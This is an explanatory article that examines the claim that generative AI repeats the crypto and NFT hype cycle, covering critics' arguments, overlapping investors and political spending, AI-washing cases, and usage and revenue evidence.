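# "AI is the new crypto": the argument that generative AI repeats the crypto and NFT hype cycle

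## What the comparison claims and who has made it

Generative AI systems learn from large collections of human work and produce text, images, code or other output on request. Since 2022, artists, journalists and technology critics have argued that the rush to fund and sell these systems repeats the boom in cryptocurrencies and NFTs that came just before it. People often shorten the argument to "AI is the new crypto", but they mean different things by it. Some mean that the people selling AI are the same people who sold crypto. Others mean that AI has no real use, or that the money will disappear as it did from crypto in 2022.

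### How crypto and NFTs rose and fell

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers share, with no central keeper. Each computer has its own copy, and shared rules determine which new entries they all accept. A token is an entry that its owner can transfer to someone else. Bitcoins are interchangeable, so they can serve as a currency, whereas each non-fungible token, or NFT, is unique. Marina Isgro, a museum curator quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, defined an NFT as "a unique piece of data registered on a blockchain" that can serve as a certificate for something else, usually a digital image. The buyer owns the entry, and anyone can still copy the image for free. "Crypto" covers all these tokens and the industry around them. Web3 was the marketing name, popular in 2021 and 2022, for a proposed internet built on them.

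NFT sales rose from $94.9 million in 2020 to $24.9 billion in 2021, according to the market tracker DappRadar (Howcroft, 2022, *NFT sales hit $25 billion in 2021*, Reuters). Two other trackers, which covered fewer sales, put the 2021 total at $18.3 billion and $15.7 billion. In March 2021 the auction house Christie's sold a single NFT artwork for $69.3 million. Some buyers resold NFTs within days at a profit. The average price of a CryptoPunk, one of a series of collectible images, rose from around $100,000 in July 2021 to nearly $500,000 in November, then fell to about $350,000 by December. Venture capitalists invested $33 billion in crypto and blockchain startups that year, according to the crypto finance firm Galaxy (Blockworks, *VCs Invested $33B in Crypto and Blockchain Startups in 2021*). They invested more than $10.5 billion of that in the last quarter, which was more than in all of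 2020.

NFT trading fell quickly in 2022. OpenSea, the largest NFT marketplace, handled a record $2.7 billion of trades on 1 May and $9.34 million on a Sunday in late August, according to Fortune (2022). Measuring from a record day exaggerates the fall. Fortune also reported that the number of users dropped by only about a third, while their average spending on those days fell from roughly $75,000 to about $390. Venture funding fell later. Sloan (2024), in *Is AI the new crypto?*, cites PitchBook figures of close to $50 billion for 2021 and 2022 together and less than $10 billion for 2023. *NFT trading volume last year was the worst since 2020* (The Block, 2025) gives DappRadar's later yearly totals for NFT trading as $57.2 billion in 2022, $16.8 billion in 2023 and $13.7 billion in 2024. The yearly total peaked in 2022 despite the collapse, presumably because trading was so heavy in the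 first months of that year.

Crypto as a whole shrank and then partly recovered, but the NFT market mostly did not recover. Galaxy's *Crypto and Blockchain Venture Capital* reports that venture investors put more than $20 billion into crypto in 2025, over twice the 2023 figure, although $3 billion of that went to one company, the financial app Revolut. The share going to NFTs and Web3 shrank. The industry weakened again in early 2026, when Galaxy counted roughly $4 billion of investment in the first quarter and Fortune (2026) described industry sentiment as at an all-time low, with AI companies getting the attention. A prediction that AI will "end like crypto" could therefore mean a partial recovery like that of the wider industry or a lasting decline like that of most of the NFT market.

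The collapse is best remembered for the failure of FTX, then the third-largest crypto exchange. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, after a rush of withdrawals exposed an $8 billion hole in its accounts. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had taken customers' deposits and used them for investments, property and political donations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years*. On 30 November, less than three weeks after the filing, OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025) describes it as the fastest-growing technology product in history. The shift from one craze to the next had begun months earlier, as NFT trading had been sinking since May and AI image generators had spread widely over the summer.

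### The artists of 2022

The comparison first took hold with those image generators, partly because people were using them to make NFTs. On 20 July 2022 OpenAI allowed commercial use of images from its generator DALL-E. Kevin Buist, a curator and critic, tweeted that selling such images as NFTs was a bad idea, and people mocked him as a Luddite. When he asked for examples of artists doing this, dozens put themselves forward. In Outland, he worried that the practice would reduce the NFT to "a financial asset attached to a vaguely painterly image". He described an overlap between the two technologies but did not argue that one was repeating the other.

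In August 2022, the Swedish artist Simon Stålenhag said that "AI art, just like NFTs," amplified everything he hated about being an artist under what he called feudal capitalism. Kotaku Australia (2022) carried the remark at the end of a long report on artists' reactions. Stålenhag complained that every promising new tool ends up with the least imaginative and most unscrupulous people, a reason that later versions of the comparison often drop. He was criticizing the people who control the tool, and he granted that the tool has promise.

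Other artists in the same report went further. RJ Palmer, who had worked on the film *Detective Pikachu*, thought one artist with AI might replace five to ten beginners. Karla Ortiz, who had worked for Marvel and HBO, expected people to lose entry-level jobs to "good enough" images, though she also said she could see herself using AI pictures as references for her own painting. They feared a product that works, at least cheaply and roughly, whereas nobody expected an NFT to take over an illustrator's job. Kotaku's reporter added that AI art's backers moved in the same circles as crypto's, citing Elon Musk's role as a co-founder of OpenAI and the sale of AI-made NFTs for millions. Neither is strong evidence, given that OpenAI dates from 2015, years before the NFT boom.

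In December 2022 the dispute reached ArtStation, a portfolio site where film and game studios look for artists to hire. AI images had begun to appear on its front page. Starting on 13 December, thousands of members uploaded the same picture, a red "no" sign across the letters "AI", until it filled the site's trending page. According to PetaPixel's *Artists Stage Mass Online Protest Against AI Image Generators*, they objected that companies had trained the generators on artists' work without permission and that the site was showing the results beside pictures that had taken hundreds of hours. ArtStation replied that its rules did not forbid AI and that it did not want to be a "gatekeeper". On 16 December it added a "NoAI" tag meant to keep work out of AI training, but artists had to attach it to each picture individually, and the protest continued.

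None of those complaints mentioned NFTs, and the comparison came from a journalist rather than from the protesters as a body. In The Mary Sue's *‘Enough’: Artists Go Viral After Firing Back at ArtStation’s New Policy*, Alyssa Shotwell recalled that the site had once cancelled an NFT plan under pressure from its users, and she doubted that it would back down again. She dated the cancellation to 2020, but The Block's *Showcase platform ArtStation steps back from NFT proof-of-concept after backlash* (2021) confirms that it happened in March 2021. The Independent's *How bad are NFTs for the environment?* reports that ArtStation apologised within hours of its announcement, and gives the main grievance as the electricity that blockchains consumed. ArtStation's users resisted both technologies in under two years, for different reasons, and the site dropped the NFT plan within hours but kept the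 AI images.

### The critics of 2023

Technology writers argued the full comparison at length the following spring. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital-rights campaigner, published *The AI hype bubble is the new crypto hype bubble* on Pluralistic on 9 March 2023. He opens with the Long Island Ice Tea company, which renamed itself Long Blockchain Corp in 2017. Its shares peaked 400% above their earlier price, though it never announced a blockchain product. Doctorow saw this as a small precursor to the frauds of 2022, and AI as their successor. He wrote that the people who had given Bankman-Fried money were now "looking for new scams". He noted that the bank Morgan Stanley, which had promoted crypto as a growth opportunity in 2021 and 2022, was now calling AI a $6 trillion one. He said AI had the hallmarks of a pump-and-dump, a scheme in which promoters talk up a price and then sell to the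 people they have persuaded. He also called AI, like blockchain, "a solution in search of a problem".

Doctorow accepted that AI could write BuzzFeed's personality quizzes and slightly improve Spotify's playlists, but argued that such uses could never add up to what the banks were forecasting. His best evidence was a trial by Matthew Salganik of Princeton, who had asked ChatGPT to help him review a colleague's paper and found it no help at all. A trial of one chatbot on one task in early 2023 is fair support for a judgement about that period, but not for much beyond it. Two other parts of the post fit poorly with its title. Doctorow remarks that giant established companies were inflating the AI bubble, which makes it unlike crypto, where young firms such as FTX did much of the selling. He is also sure that employers will use AI to push down wages, but it is hard to see how they could do that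 with a product that has no use.

Amy Castor and David Gerard had spent years writing critically about crypto when they published *Get in loser, we're pivoting to AI* on 3 June 2023. Castor introduced it on her blog as something they had begun for a laugh. They argued that AI is "the same grift" and "frequently the same grifters". Critics use "grift" to mean making money from other people's credulity, whether or not a law is broken. Under the heading "AI is the new NFT", they listed venture firms and companies that had moved from crypto to AI. Yet they also wrote that the technology "is interesting and does things", and that the code from GitHub's AI programming assistant "frequently works". They objected to what employers did with it. A manager who believes the sales pitch can replace workers with a tool that does their job badly. Their strongest example is the National Eating Disorders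 Association in the United States, which replaced its helpline staff with a chatbot four days after the staff unionised, then backtracked after the bot gave users harmful advice.

One reader of the piece thought even this version was unfair. He used image-recognition software of the same general type at work and found it useful, whereas he thought anyone running a system on a blockchain could make it more efficient by removing the blockchain.

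Five days later, Anil Dash, a writer and technologist, accused the industry of building another "Web3"-style froth bubble, but for a different reason. In *Today's AI is unreasonable*, Dash (2023) argues that engineers can build on a system only if they can predict what it will do. The same input should give the same output, so that they can reproduce a fault and trace it. A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, for reasons nobody can state. Dash concedes that its answers can be useful and even correct by accident, but he thinks it reckless to rebuild whole industries on it.

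This is a serious complaint about AI, but it fits crypto poorly. Blockchains had other faults, but they are about as predictable as software gets, and promoters used that predictability to sell them. Dash seems to be comparing the investors. Castor and Gerard quote him elsewhere as saying that venture capitalists were following the playbook they had used for crypto, and before that for Uber and Airbnb, of breaking the law as hard as possible and then getting new laws written around the result.

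In the spring of 2024, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, made part of the same criticism. He told the *Financial Times* that the money pouring into AI brought with it "a whole attendant bunch of hype and maybe some grifting", as in "other hyped-up areas" such as crypto. In the longer quotation in Quartz, he also called the research behind the hype "phenomenal" and said AI was in some ways "not hyped enough". Hassabis has an obvious interest in separating serious laboratories like his own from the opportunists, but his remark makes it hard to dismiss the complaint about sales methods as prejudice from outsiders.

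### Four claims in one slogan

The comparison combines four claims. The first is that the people who promoted crypto now promote AI. The second is that AI is sold with the same techniques as crypto, including fraud. The third is that AI, like NFTs, has little real use despite the promotion. The fourth is that the AI boom will end as the crypto boom did and leave little of value. Hardly anyone makes all four claims without reservation.

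| | People | Methods | Usefulness | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stålenhag, in Kotaku Australia | Yes, of a type of person | No | No, calls such tools promising | No |
| Doctorow, in Pluralistic | Yes | Yes | Yes, apart from trivial uses | Yes |
| Castor and Gerard | Yes | Yes | In part: it "does things" | Only by analogy with AI's past slumps |
| Dash | Yes, of investors | Yes, of investors | In part: too unpredictable to build on | Implied by "bubble" |
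| Hassabis, in Sloan and Quartz | No | In part | Denies it | No |

The claims also need different evidence, and proving one does little to prove the next. If every crypto investor of 2021 had moved into AI by 2023, that would be a good reason to discount what they say about AI, since their last recommendation went badly. It would not show that a chatbot fails to write working code, because investors chase whatever is growing, and useful things grow too. The argument depends mostly on the usefulness claim. If that claim is true, the crash claim follows fairly easily, because a product nobody needs cannot earn back what investors have spent on it. If it is false, AI differs from NFTs in the respect that matters most to anyone deciding whether to use it, even if the people and methods claims are both true.

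### Hype, fraud and bubbles

Much of the confusion comes from writers on both booms using "hype," "fraud" and "speculative bubble" almost interchangeably. Hype is promotion that promises more than the evidence supports, though the promoter may sincerely believe it. Fraud is deception for gain, which a court can establish. In a speculative bubble, asset prices rise well above what the assets can earn and stay there because each buyer hopes to sell for more. A bubble can form without deception, since buyers of CryptoPunks, for example, could see exactly what they were getting and still pay $500,000.

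Doctorow's second essay, *What Kind of Bubble is AI?* (2023), published nine months after his first, supplies the best cases for keeping the three apart. He argues that the dotcom boom of the late 1990s was a terrible bubble around a useful technology. When it burst, it left cheap servers and office space, and a generation of young people who had learned to program at investors' expense. WorldCom, an American telephone company, was a gigantic fraud, but he notes that it left optical fibre in the ground that still carries traffic. In his view, crypto and NFTs left almost nothing except some programmers who had learned the language Rust and "a lot of bad digital art". That is too harsh on crypto as a whole, given the investment that returned in 2025, but it is close to right for NFTs, which had few uses besides resale.

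FTX belongs under fraud because Bankman-Fried took deposits he had promised to keep safe, which would have been a crime however useful crypto was. AI cases need to be classified with the same care. Sloan compares AI with crypto because criminals use AI to clone voices, impersonate people's relatives and extract money. Those criminals are using AI as a tool, and the swindle depends on the technology working. A company that sells investors an AI product it does not have is much closer to Long Blockchain. Doctorow's phrase from March, "pump-and-dump", is narrower still because it requires promoters to sell before the price drops. A firm that spends heavily on its own computers and keeps them may badly misjudge demand, but it will bear the loss itself.

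By December Doctorow no longer flatly equated AI with blockchain. He wrote that AI was still a bubble and still "full of fraud", but that this did not settle whether anything of value would remain. He now thought that depended on whether enough customers would pay to keep the largest models running. He doubted they would, but no longer claimed to know.

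## The same investors, promoters and sales methods

Some of crypto's best-known backers turned to AI, a few of them before ChatGPT came out. In the autumn of 2022, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose wrote that generative AI had replaced crypto as the fashion in Silicon Valley. Aidan Ryan, a reporter at The Information, noticed that his newsroom was covering OpenAI's and Stability AI's efforts to raise money, where a year earlier it had covered crypto firms. But he wondered whether crypto investment had really gone out of style.

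### Investors and founders who changed subject

Sequoia Capital put more than $200 million into FTX, lost all of it and turned to generative AI. This is weak evidence that the two booms are alike, because a firm that invests in every large technology boom was likely to invest in both. Sequoia had also backed Apple in the 1970s and Google in the 1990s.

Paradigm is a clearer case, because it began as a crypto investor. It too had backed FTX. After FTX collapsed, Paradigm indicated that it would put more money into AI. This annoyed crypto entrepreneurs and some of its own backers, and its co-founder Matt Huang had to say publicly that the firm was not abandoning crypto. Schwartz (2025), in *Crypto VC giant Paradigm makes $50 million bet on decentralized AI startup*, describes its largest AI investment up to then, in Nous Research, which trains models on computers scattered around the world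 and planned to use a blockchain to reward the people who lend them. A Nous founder told Schwartz that AI researchers distrusted crypto because it left "a lot of room for grift", which is roughly what the critics say. In July 2026 Paradigm raised another $1.2 billion for crypto, AI and robotics, according to The Block's *Paradigm raises $1.2 billion fourth fund* (2026). Two other crypto investors, Framework and Haun, had also widened their remits. Crypto's troubles gave them a reason to do so. That February, Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Crashes Rattle Venture Capitalists After $19 Billion Haul* (2026) described such funds as having an "identity crisis".

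Individuals also moved from crypto to AI. Guy Oseary, who had backed the NFT marketplace OpenSea and the company behind the Bored Ape images, announced a $240 million AI fund in 2023. Nuke Goldstein, a co-founder of the failed crypto lender Celsius, started an AI company. The prison term reported in *Celsius Network founder sentenced to 12 years in prison* (Neumeister, 2025) was given to Alexander Mashinsky, Celsius's former chief executive, not to Goldstein. One investor who reviewed about 200 crypto start-ups a week said that around 20 of them, or one in ten, were turning to AI.

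The game company Irreverent Labs is one example of such a turn. In May 2022 it announced that it had raised $40 million, in a round led by one of Andreessen Horowitz's crypto investors, for a game about fighting robot chickens, each of them an NFT. A year later it was presenting the game as a showcase for its AI tools. Fast Company Middle East's *The crypto-to-AI pivot was a mirage* argues that this was only a change of emphasis, since the chickens were always going to have AI-generated characters. The 2022 announcement supports this. But the article also grants that companies like this one "adjusted their sales pitch" once investors wanted AI, and the sales pitch is what the critics object to.

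Guillaume Verdon and Sam Altman are often mentioned too, but they are weaker examples because neither came to AI from crypto. Verdon worked on quantum computing at Google and became a leader of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to develop as fast as possible. He ran an NFT business on the side and kept some of the vocabulary. Fortune (2023) quotes him defending billionaires' power as "proof-of-stake voting", after the blockchain method in which people who put up more tokens get more say. Altman co-founded OpenAI and only later Worldcoin, which gives people crypto in return for a scan of their irises. In *Beware of crypto grifters looking to crash the AI party* (2023), Kathleen Breitman, a co-founder of the blockchain Tezos, dismissed Worldcoin as a "gimmick" that Bankman-Fried had funded and Altman led. Selling both technologies at the same time may hurt Altman's credibility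 more than switching would have, but it does not make AI an offshoot of crypto.

### How much of AI came from crypto

The claim that crypto people run AI depends on what share of AI's money and staff came from crypto. That share looks small, with one large exception. Before FTX failed, the crypto exchange and its sister trading firm invested about $500 million in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for a stake of around 8%. This was most of what Anthropic raised in its 2022 funding round, so crypto was an important source of funding for what is now a leading AI laboratory. FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to help repay creditors.

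Large technology companies soon outspent that. Microsoft put another $10 billion into OpenAI in January 2023. In the first quarter of 2026, AI companies raised about $242 billion, around 80% of the world's venture funding, according to Crunchbase data in PYMNTS's *Venture Capital Gravitates to Crypto-AI Combo Projects*. Paradigm's whole new fund, only part of which will go to AI, equals half of one percent of that amount. All the venture money that crypto attracted in 2021 and 2022, close to $50 billion by PitchBook's count, equals about a fifth of it. AI research also has a separate history from crypto. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models, in 2017, drawing on decades of university work.

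The best available figure for staff moving from crypto to AI comes from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm that invests in both. *Crypto lost 1,000 jobs to AI since ChatGPT launched* (Garcia, 2025) reports the firm's estimate that around 1,000 workers had left crypto for AI start-ups since November 2022, and that crypto companies had gained as many from finance, technology and other industries. The firm's crypto arm raised $2.2 billion in 2021 and $4.5 billion in 2022 and holds a stake in Worldcoin, so the firm benefits if crypto seems able to replace the people it loses, and it has most reason to understate the outflow. Even an outflow three times as large would be small compared with the AI workforce, as OpenAI alone had several thousand employees by then.

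Another weakness of the count as a reply to the critics is that it gives a junior engineer the same weight as the head of a fund, although the critics were not complaining about junior engineers.

### Miners who became landlords

Crypto's buildings and power supplies moved to AI more completely than its staff did. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, began in 2017 as a crypto mining firm called Atlantic Crypto, according to Fortune (2025). Miners earn new coins by running computers that compete to add entries to a blockchain. CoreWeave mined Ethereum with graphics processors that also suit AI. In September 2022 Ethereum switched to a method that needs no mining, which ended that business. CoreWeave was already renting chips to AI customers as a sideline, according to The Block's account of its stock-market filing, so it expanded that.

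CoreWeave's revenue rose from $229 million in 2023 to $1.9 billion in 2024, and reached $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, quotes an analyst who still called it "a structurally challenged business". The company lost $709 million in that quarter, up from $110 million a year earlier, according to dpa-AFX's *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss* (2026).

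Bitcoin miners could not make the same change, because their specialised chips cannot run AI, but their sites are useful to AI companies. In *Where AI meets blockchain*, a University of Cambridge analysis, Wu (2026) explains that a new grid connection now takes three to five years, and miners already have connections, cooling systems and buildings. In the simplest deals, the miner provides a building with power and the AI company brings its own chips. Some miners run the AI chips themselves, as IREN does under a $9.7 billion contract with Microsoft. Publicly listed miners have announced more than $70 billion of such contracts, and several may soon earn most of their money from AI.

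The claim that the same people are involved in crypto and AI is literally true of the miners, but that does little to support the wider argument. Microsoft needed electricity sooner than a utility could supply it, and presumably signed for that reason rather than because a miner had persuaded it to believe in AI.

### A political campaign copied from crypto

AI's backers copied crypto most openly in politics. In 2024 the crypto industry spent about $135 million through Fairshake, a network of super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on American elections). Fairshake helped candidates who favoured crypto and attacked those who did not, often in advertisements that never mentioned crypto. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, with more than $100 million, to do the same for AI.

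The two networks share staff. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* reports that Josh Vlasto, Fairshake's spokesman, co-founded Leading the Future, and Fortune (2025) listed him as working for both. Chris Lehane directed much of the crypto exchange Coinbase's political work and later, as OpenAI's head of global affairs, joined early discussions about the need for industry-friendly AI policies. He had put similar pressure on politicians for Airbnb before his work for Coinbase, so the method is older than crypto's use of it.

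The donors overlap less. Claypool (2026) tabulated contributions in *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs*, written for the campaign group Public Citizen. Andreessen Horowitz, a top contributor to Fairshake in 2024, gave $50 million of the $75.1 million that Leading the Future had received, and Brockman and his wife gave another $25 million. The crypto companies Ripple and Coinbase stayed with Fairshake and gave it $81.5 million. Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook*, reports that the investor Ron Conway also backed Leading the Future, after an alliance with Fairshake that had left him angry by the summer of 2024.

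AI's political money was also divided in a way that crypto's was not. Public First, a network with substantial backing from Anthropic, wants stronger regulation and is a rival to Leading the Future. The two fought over Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had co-written a state AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him (Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). He lost to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety. Over the 2026 campaign, AI groups spent $50.2 million to help Democrats and $28.8 million to help Republicans, while crypto groups spent nearly three times as much on Republicans as on Democrats (White (2026), *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*).

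Crypto's method of election spending worked less well for the AI groups than it had for crypto. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found shortly before the November vote that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and attributed their caution to public anger about data centres and jobs. In *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, Piper (2026) had argued in June that crypto's method depends on voters not caring about the subject, and that they do care about AI. That is probably part of the explanation, but by November the method was failing for crypto too. The industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate, and he won. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) calculated that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites and 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

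### New names, tokens and the fear of being left behind

The claim about sales methods also covers sales to investors and the public. In 2017 a company raised its share price by renaming itself Long Blockchain. In January 2023 BuzzFeed told its staff that it would use OpenAI's technology for quizzes and other content, and its shares more than doubled in a day. BuzzFeed did publish the quizzes, whereas Long had no blockchain product behind its new name. In both cases the share price rose because of a fashionable word, long before anyone could know what the technology would earn.

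The same thing happened with the internet. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) studied companies that added ".com" or a similar internet term to their names in 1998 and 1999. The companies' shares beat the market by about 74% over the ten days around the announcement, and the gain was similar whether or not the company did much business online. Investors who paid extra for a new name made a mistake, even though the internet turned out to be extremely useful.

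Promoters of both crypto and AI also warn people that they will be left behind. Crypto enthusiasts told doubters to "have fun staying poor". AI's promoters tell workers that they will lose their jobs to someone who uses AI, a line that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has repeated. The pressure is similar, but token holders gained directly when a frightened newcomer bought in, because new buyers kept the price up. Huang's company gains from AI sales too, but whether his prediction about jobs is right doesn't depend on how many people act on it. Critics complain that influencers who once promoted NFTs now sell AI tips and courses, which is plausible, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Some of the audience did move from crypto to AI. PYMNTS's *Crypto Stocks Suffer as Investors Send AI Soaring* quotes an investor who made the switch and felt like "a cave man who found fire".

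Some promoters sell crypto tokens with an AI theme. Breitman predicted three kinds in 2023: tokens that pay for an AI service, tokens that reward people for handing over personal data, and tokens that just have "AI" or "GPT" in the name. She warned that sellers would exploit the two meanings of "token", which in AI is a word or part of a word that a model processes and has nothing to do with blockchains. Breitman had a token of her own to defend, but Wu's later figures support much of her suspicion. The computing network io.net lists 327,000 registered devices, partly because of fake sign-ups in 2024, but only roughly 2,000 to 7,000 are active on a typical day. Chutes, a part of the Bittensor network, gives out tokens worth 20 to 40 times what its customers pay. These networks have also done some real work. In early 2026, more than 70 independent operators jointly trained a language model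 that matched commercially used ones on standard tests. The comparison with crypto fits AI tokens exactly because they are a form of crypto, but they make up only 1–2% of the crypto market.

Thieves have used AI's popularity to attract victims. In 2024, the security company Recorded Future reported on Vortax, a fake meeting app that was advertised as having AI features and had a website, a blog and social-media accounts. People who installed it got programs that steal passwords and crypto.

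### AI washing and the regulators

AI washing means claiming that a product or company uses AI when it does not, or uses far less than stated. Delphia, an investment adviser in Toronto, is a well-documented case. From 2019 it told clients that it fed their personal data to an AI that could spot promising companies before everyone else. In 2021 Delphia admitted to examiners from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment advisers, that it had never used its clients' data in that way and had not built an algorithm that could. It corrected some of its statements but kept making similar ones until August 2023. In March 2024 the SEC found that Delphia had misled its clients. To reach that finding, the SEC did not need to decide whether AI can pick shares, only whether Delphia had the technology it described. Delphia paid a $225,000 penalty without admitting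 or denying the findings.

Nate, a shopping app, raised more than $40 million by promising to complete online purchases automatically. Federal prosecutors charged its founder with fraud in April 2025, alleging that the true rate of automation was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines were entering the orders by hand. If the allegations are true, this suggests that the technology of the time could not do the task, since a founder with working software would not have needed the contractors.

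The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has pursued AI schemes more like the ones small crypto investors encountered. In September 2024 it announced five cases together, including one against Ascend, which sold people online shops and claimed its AI tools would turn the shops into a steady income. The commission alleged that customers lost at least $25 million. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the commission said the company had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer.

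These cases confirm the fraud part of the claim about sales methods, but they are small by crypto's standards. The shortfall in FTX's accounts was about 200 times what Nate raised. That comparison may understate fraud in AI, because regulators usually act late and FTX looked sound to most of its investors until the month it failed.

### What a promoter's record can prove

The arrival of opportunists shows only that a field is fashionable. A programmer can test whether an AI assistant works by running the code it writes, regardless of who funded the assistant.

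Critics can reasonably reply that most of what promoters say cannot be tested that way. CoreWeave's filing for its stock-market launch cited a forecast that AI would add $20 trillion to the world economy by 2030. Nobody buying shares at the time could check that number, or the $6 trillion that Morgan Stanley had forecast after promoting crypto. Buyers had to decide how far to trust the people presenting these forecasts, so it is reasonable to ask how those people's last forecasts turned out.

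However, a critic who lists only the crypto investments is selecting the evidence, and venture investors expect many of their investments to fail. Sequoia also backed Apple and Google, so its loss on FTX is weak evidence that it cannot recognise a growing industry. The loss is much better evidence about how carefully Sequoia checks a company it is excited about, which matters to anyone relying on its enthusiasm for a particular AI start-up.

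## Whether AI has the users and revenue that NFTs lacked

In December 2023, Doctorow asked whether enough customers would pay to keep the largest models running, a test that doesn't depend on who is selling AI. He doubted they would, and thought the answer would show whether AI was like the dotcoms or like crypto. Anthropic's stock-market filing in the autumn of 2026 supplied much of the evidence he lacked. The filing is evidence against his view at present costs, but it is much less reassuring about future costs.

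### Doctorow's test and his 2026 position

Doctorow was more worried about the cost of running a model than the cost of building it. He wrote that someone could buy a bankrupt AI company's model and servers for pennies on the dollar but would still have to pay for the electricity used by every query.

Doctorow then sorted the uses of AI by how serious a mistake would be, and could not think of any use that both paid well and tolerated errors. A flawed picture of a role-playing character does little harm, but people pay little for such pictures. Radiology, driving and hiring involve far more money, but AI models produce false information, so a person has to check their output. A radiologist who uses AI properly spends as long on each X-ray as before, compares the result with the AI's, and looks again if they disagree. That makes radiology more accurate but also more expensive, whereas AI companies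 were promising employers lower costs. Doctorow gave the example of Cruise, a driverless taxi company that employed 1.5 remote supervisors for every car in place of one low-paid driver.

Doctorow's argument is weakest in assuming that checking the work takes as long as doing it. That may be true of X-rays, but a programmer can often test code much faster than she could write it. Within days, a reader commented under the essay that GitHub's coding assistant would make all programming faster, and a programmer replied that it saved him a few percent. The programmer may well have been right in 2023, but Doctorow's conclusion holds only if the savings stay that small.

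Doctorow's 2026 book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, treats the investment bubble as more important than what the technology can or cannot do, according to Rozenshtein, Klonick and colleagues' (2026) introduction to an interview with him. A "reverse centaur" is a person who assists a machine, whereas a "centaur" is a person assisted by one. His example of a reverse centaur in Ars Technica's *How to burst the AI bubble* (2026) is an Amazon delivery driver whose every move is monitored by AI cameras.

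In Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced*, Doctorow explained why he thinks such bubbles recur. Investors pay more for shares in a growing company, and its managers can use those shares to buy other companies. Once the company has saturated its market, its managers need a new story about growth, and AI is the latest. He said the bubble had doubled from $700 billion to $1.4 trillion since he wrote the book, and he wanted it to burst before it grew further. But he also called AI a "normal technology", mostly a kind of plugin, and said he had found some plugins very useful, which is far from saying that AI is like an NFT.

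### What the models can do

Critics in 2023 often called ChatGPT scaled-up autocomplete. This description badly understated what such systems could achieve, though it was roughly right about the mechanism, since developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of a text. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), although mathematicians dispute how much credit OpenAI deserves. In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, according to the computer scientist Scott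 Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

These results show that a model can fail many times and still be valuable when its work is easy to check, because the checker throws out the failures. Most office work has no automatic checker like Lean. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Doctorow's argument still applies to much of this kind of work, where an expert has to read all of a model's output before relying on it.

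### Who uses it

OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, and more than a billion people now use AI of some kind. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that about a quarter of American businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup found in the third quarter of 2026 that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

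Crypto had many owners too. In the Federal Reserve's household survey for 2021, near the height of the boom, 12% of American adults had held or used cryptocurrency in the past year, but only 2% had used it to buy something or make a payment. Most of the rest held it as an investment, and NFTs had even fewer uses than cryptocurrency.

Wide use does not prove large benefits. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, the same share as before. That is a poor result for a technology whose promoters forecast trillions in gains. But it doesn't show that AI is useless, because companies can find a tool helpful without seeing an effect on profit. An employee who finishes a report an hour early may spend the hour on something that earns nothing.

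### What customers are paying for

Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 13 times as much as in the same months of 2025, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). It also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the period, which sounds catastrophic, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements. The operating figures are more useful for Doctorow's test, because they compare what customers paid with what it cost to run the business. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gives them for the last two quarters:

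| Anthropic, 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

The adjusted margin leaves out employees' stock-based pay and a charge for matching their charitable donations. Anthropic attributed its third-quarter loss mainly to computing power bought at short notice, which costs significantly more than under its long contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this short-notice computing power cost $5 billion. But without the donation charge, which was $2 billion and involved no cash, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its customers are therefore roughly covering its present costs,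 which Doctorow doubted would happen.

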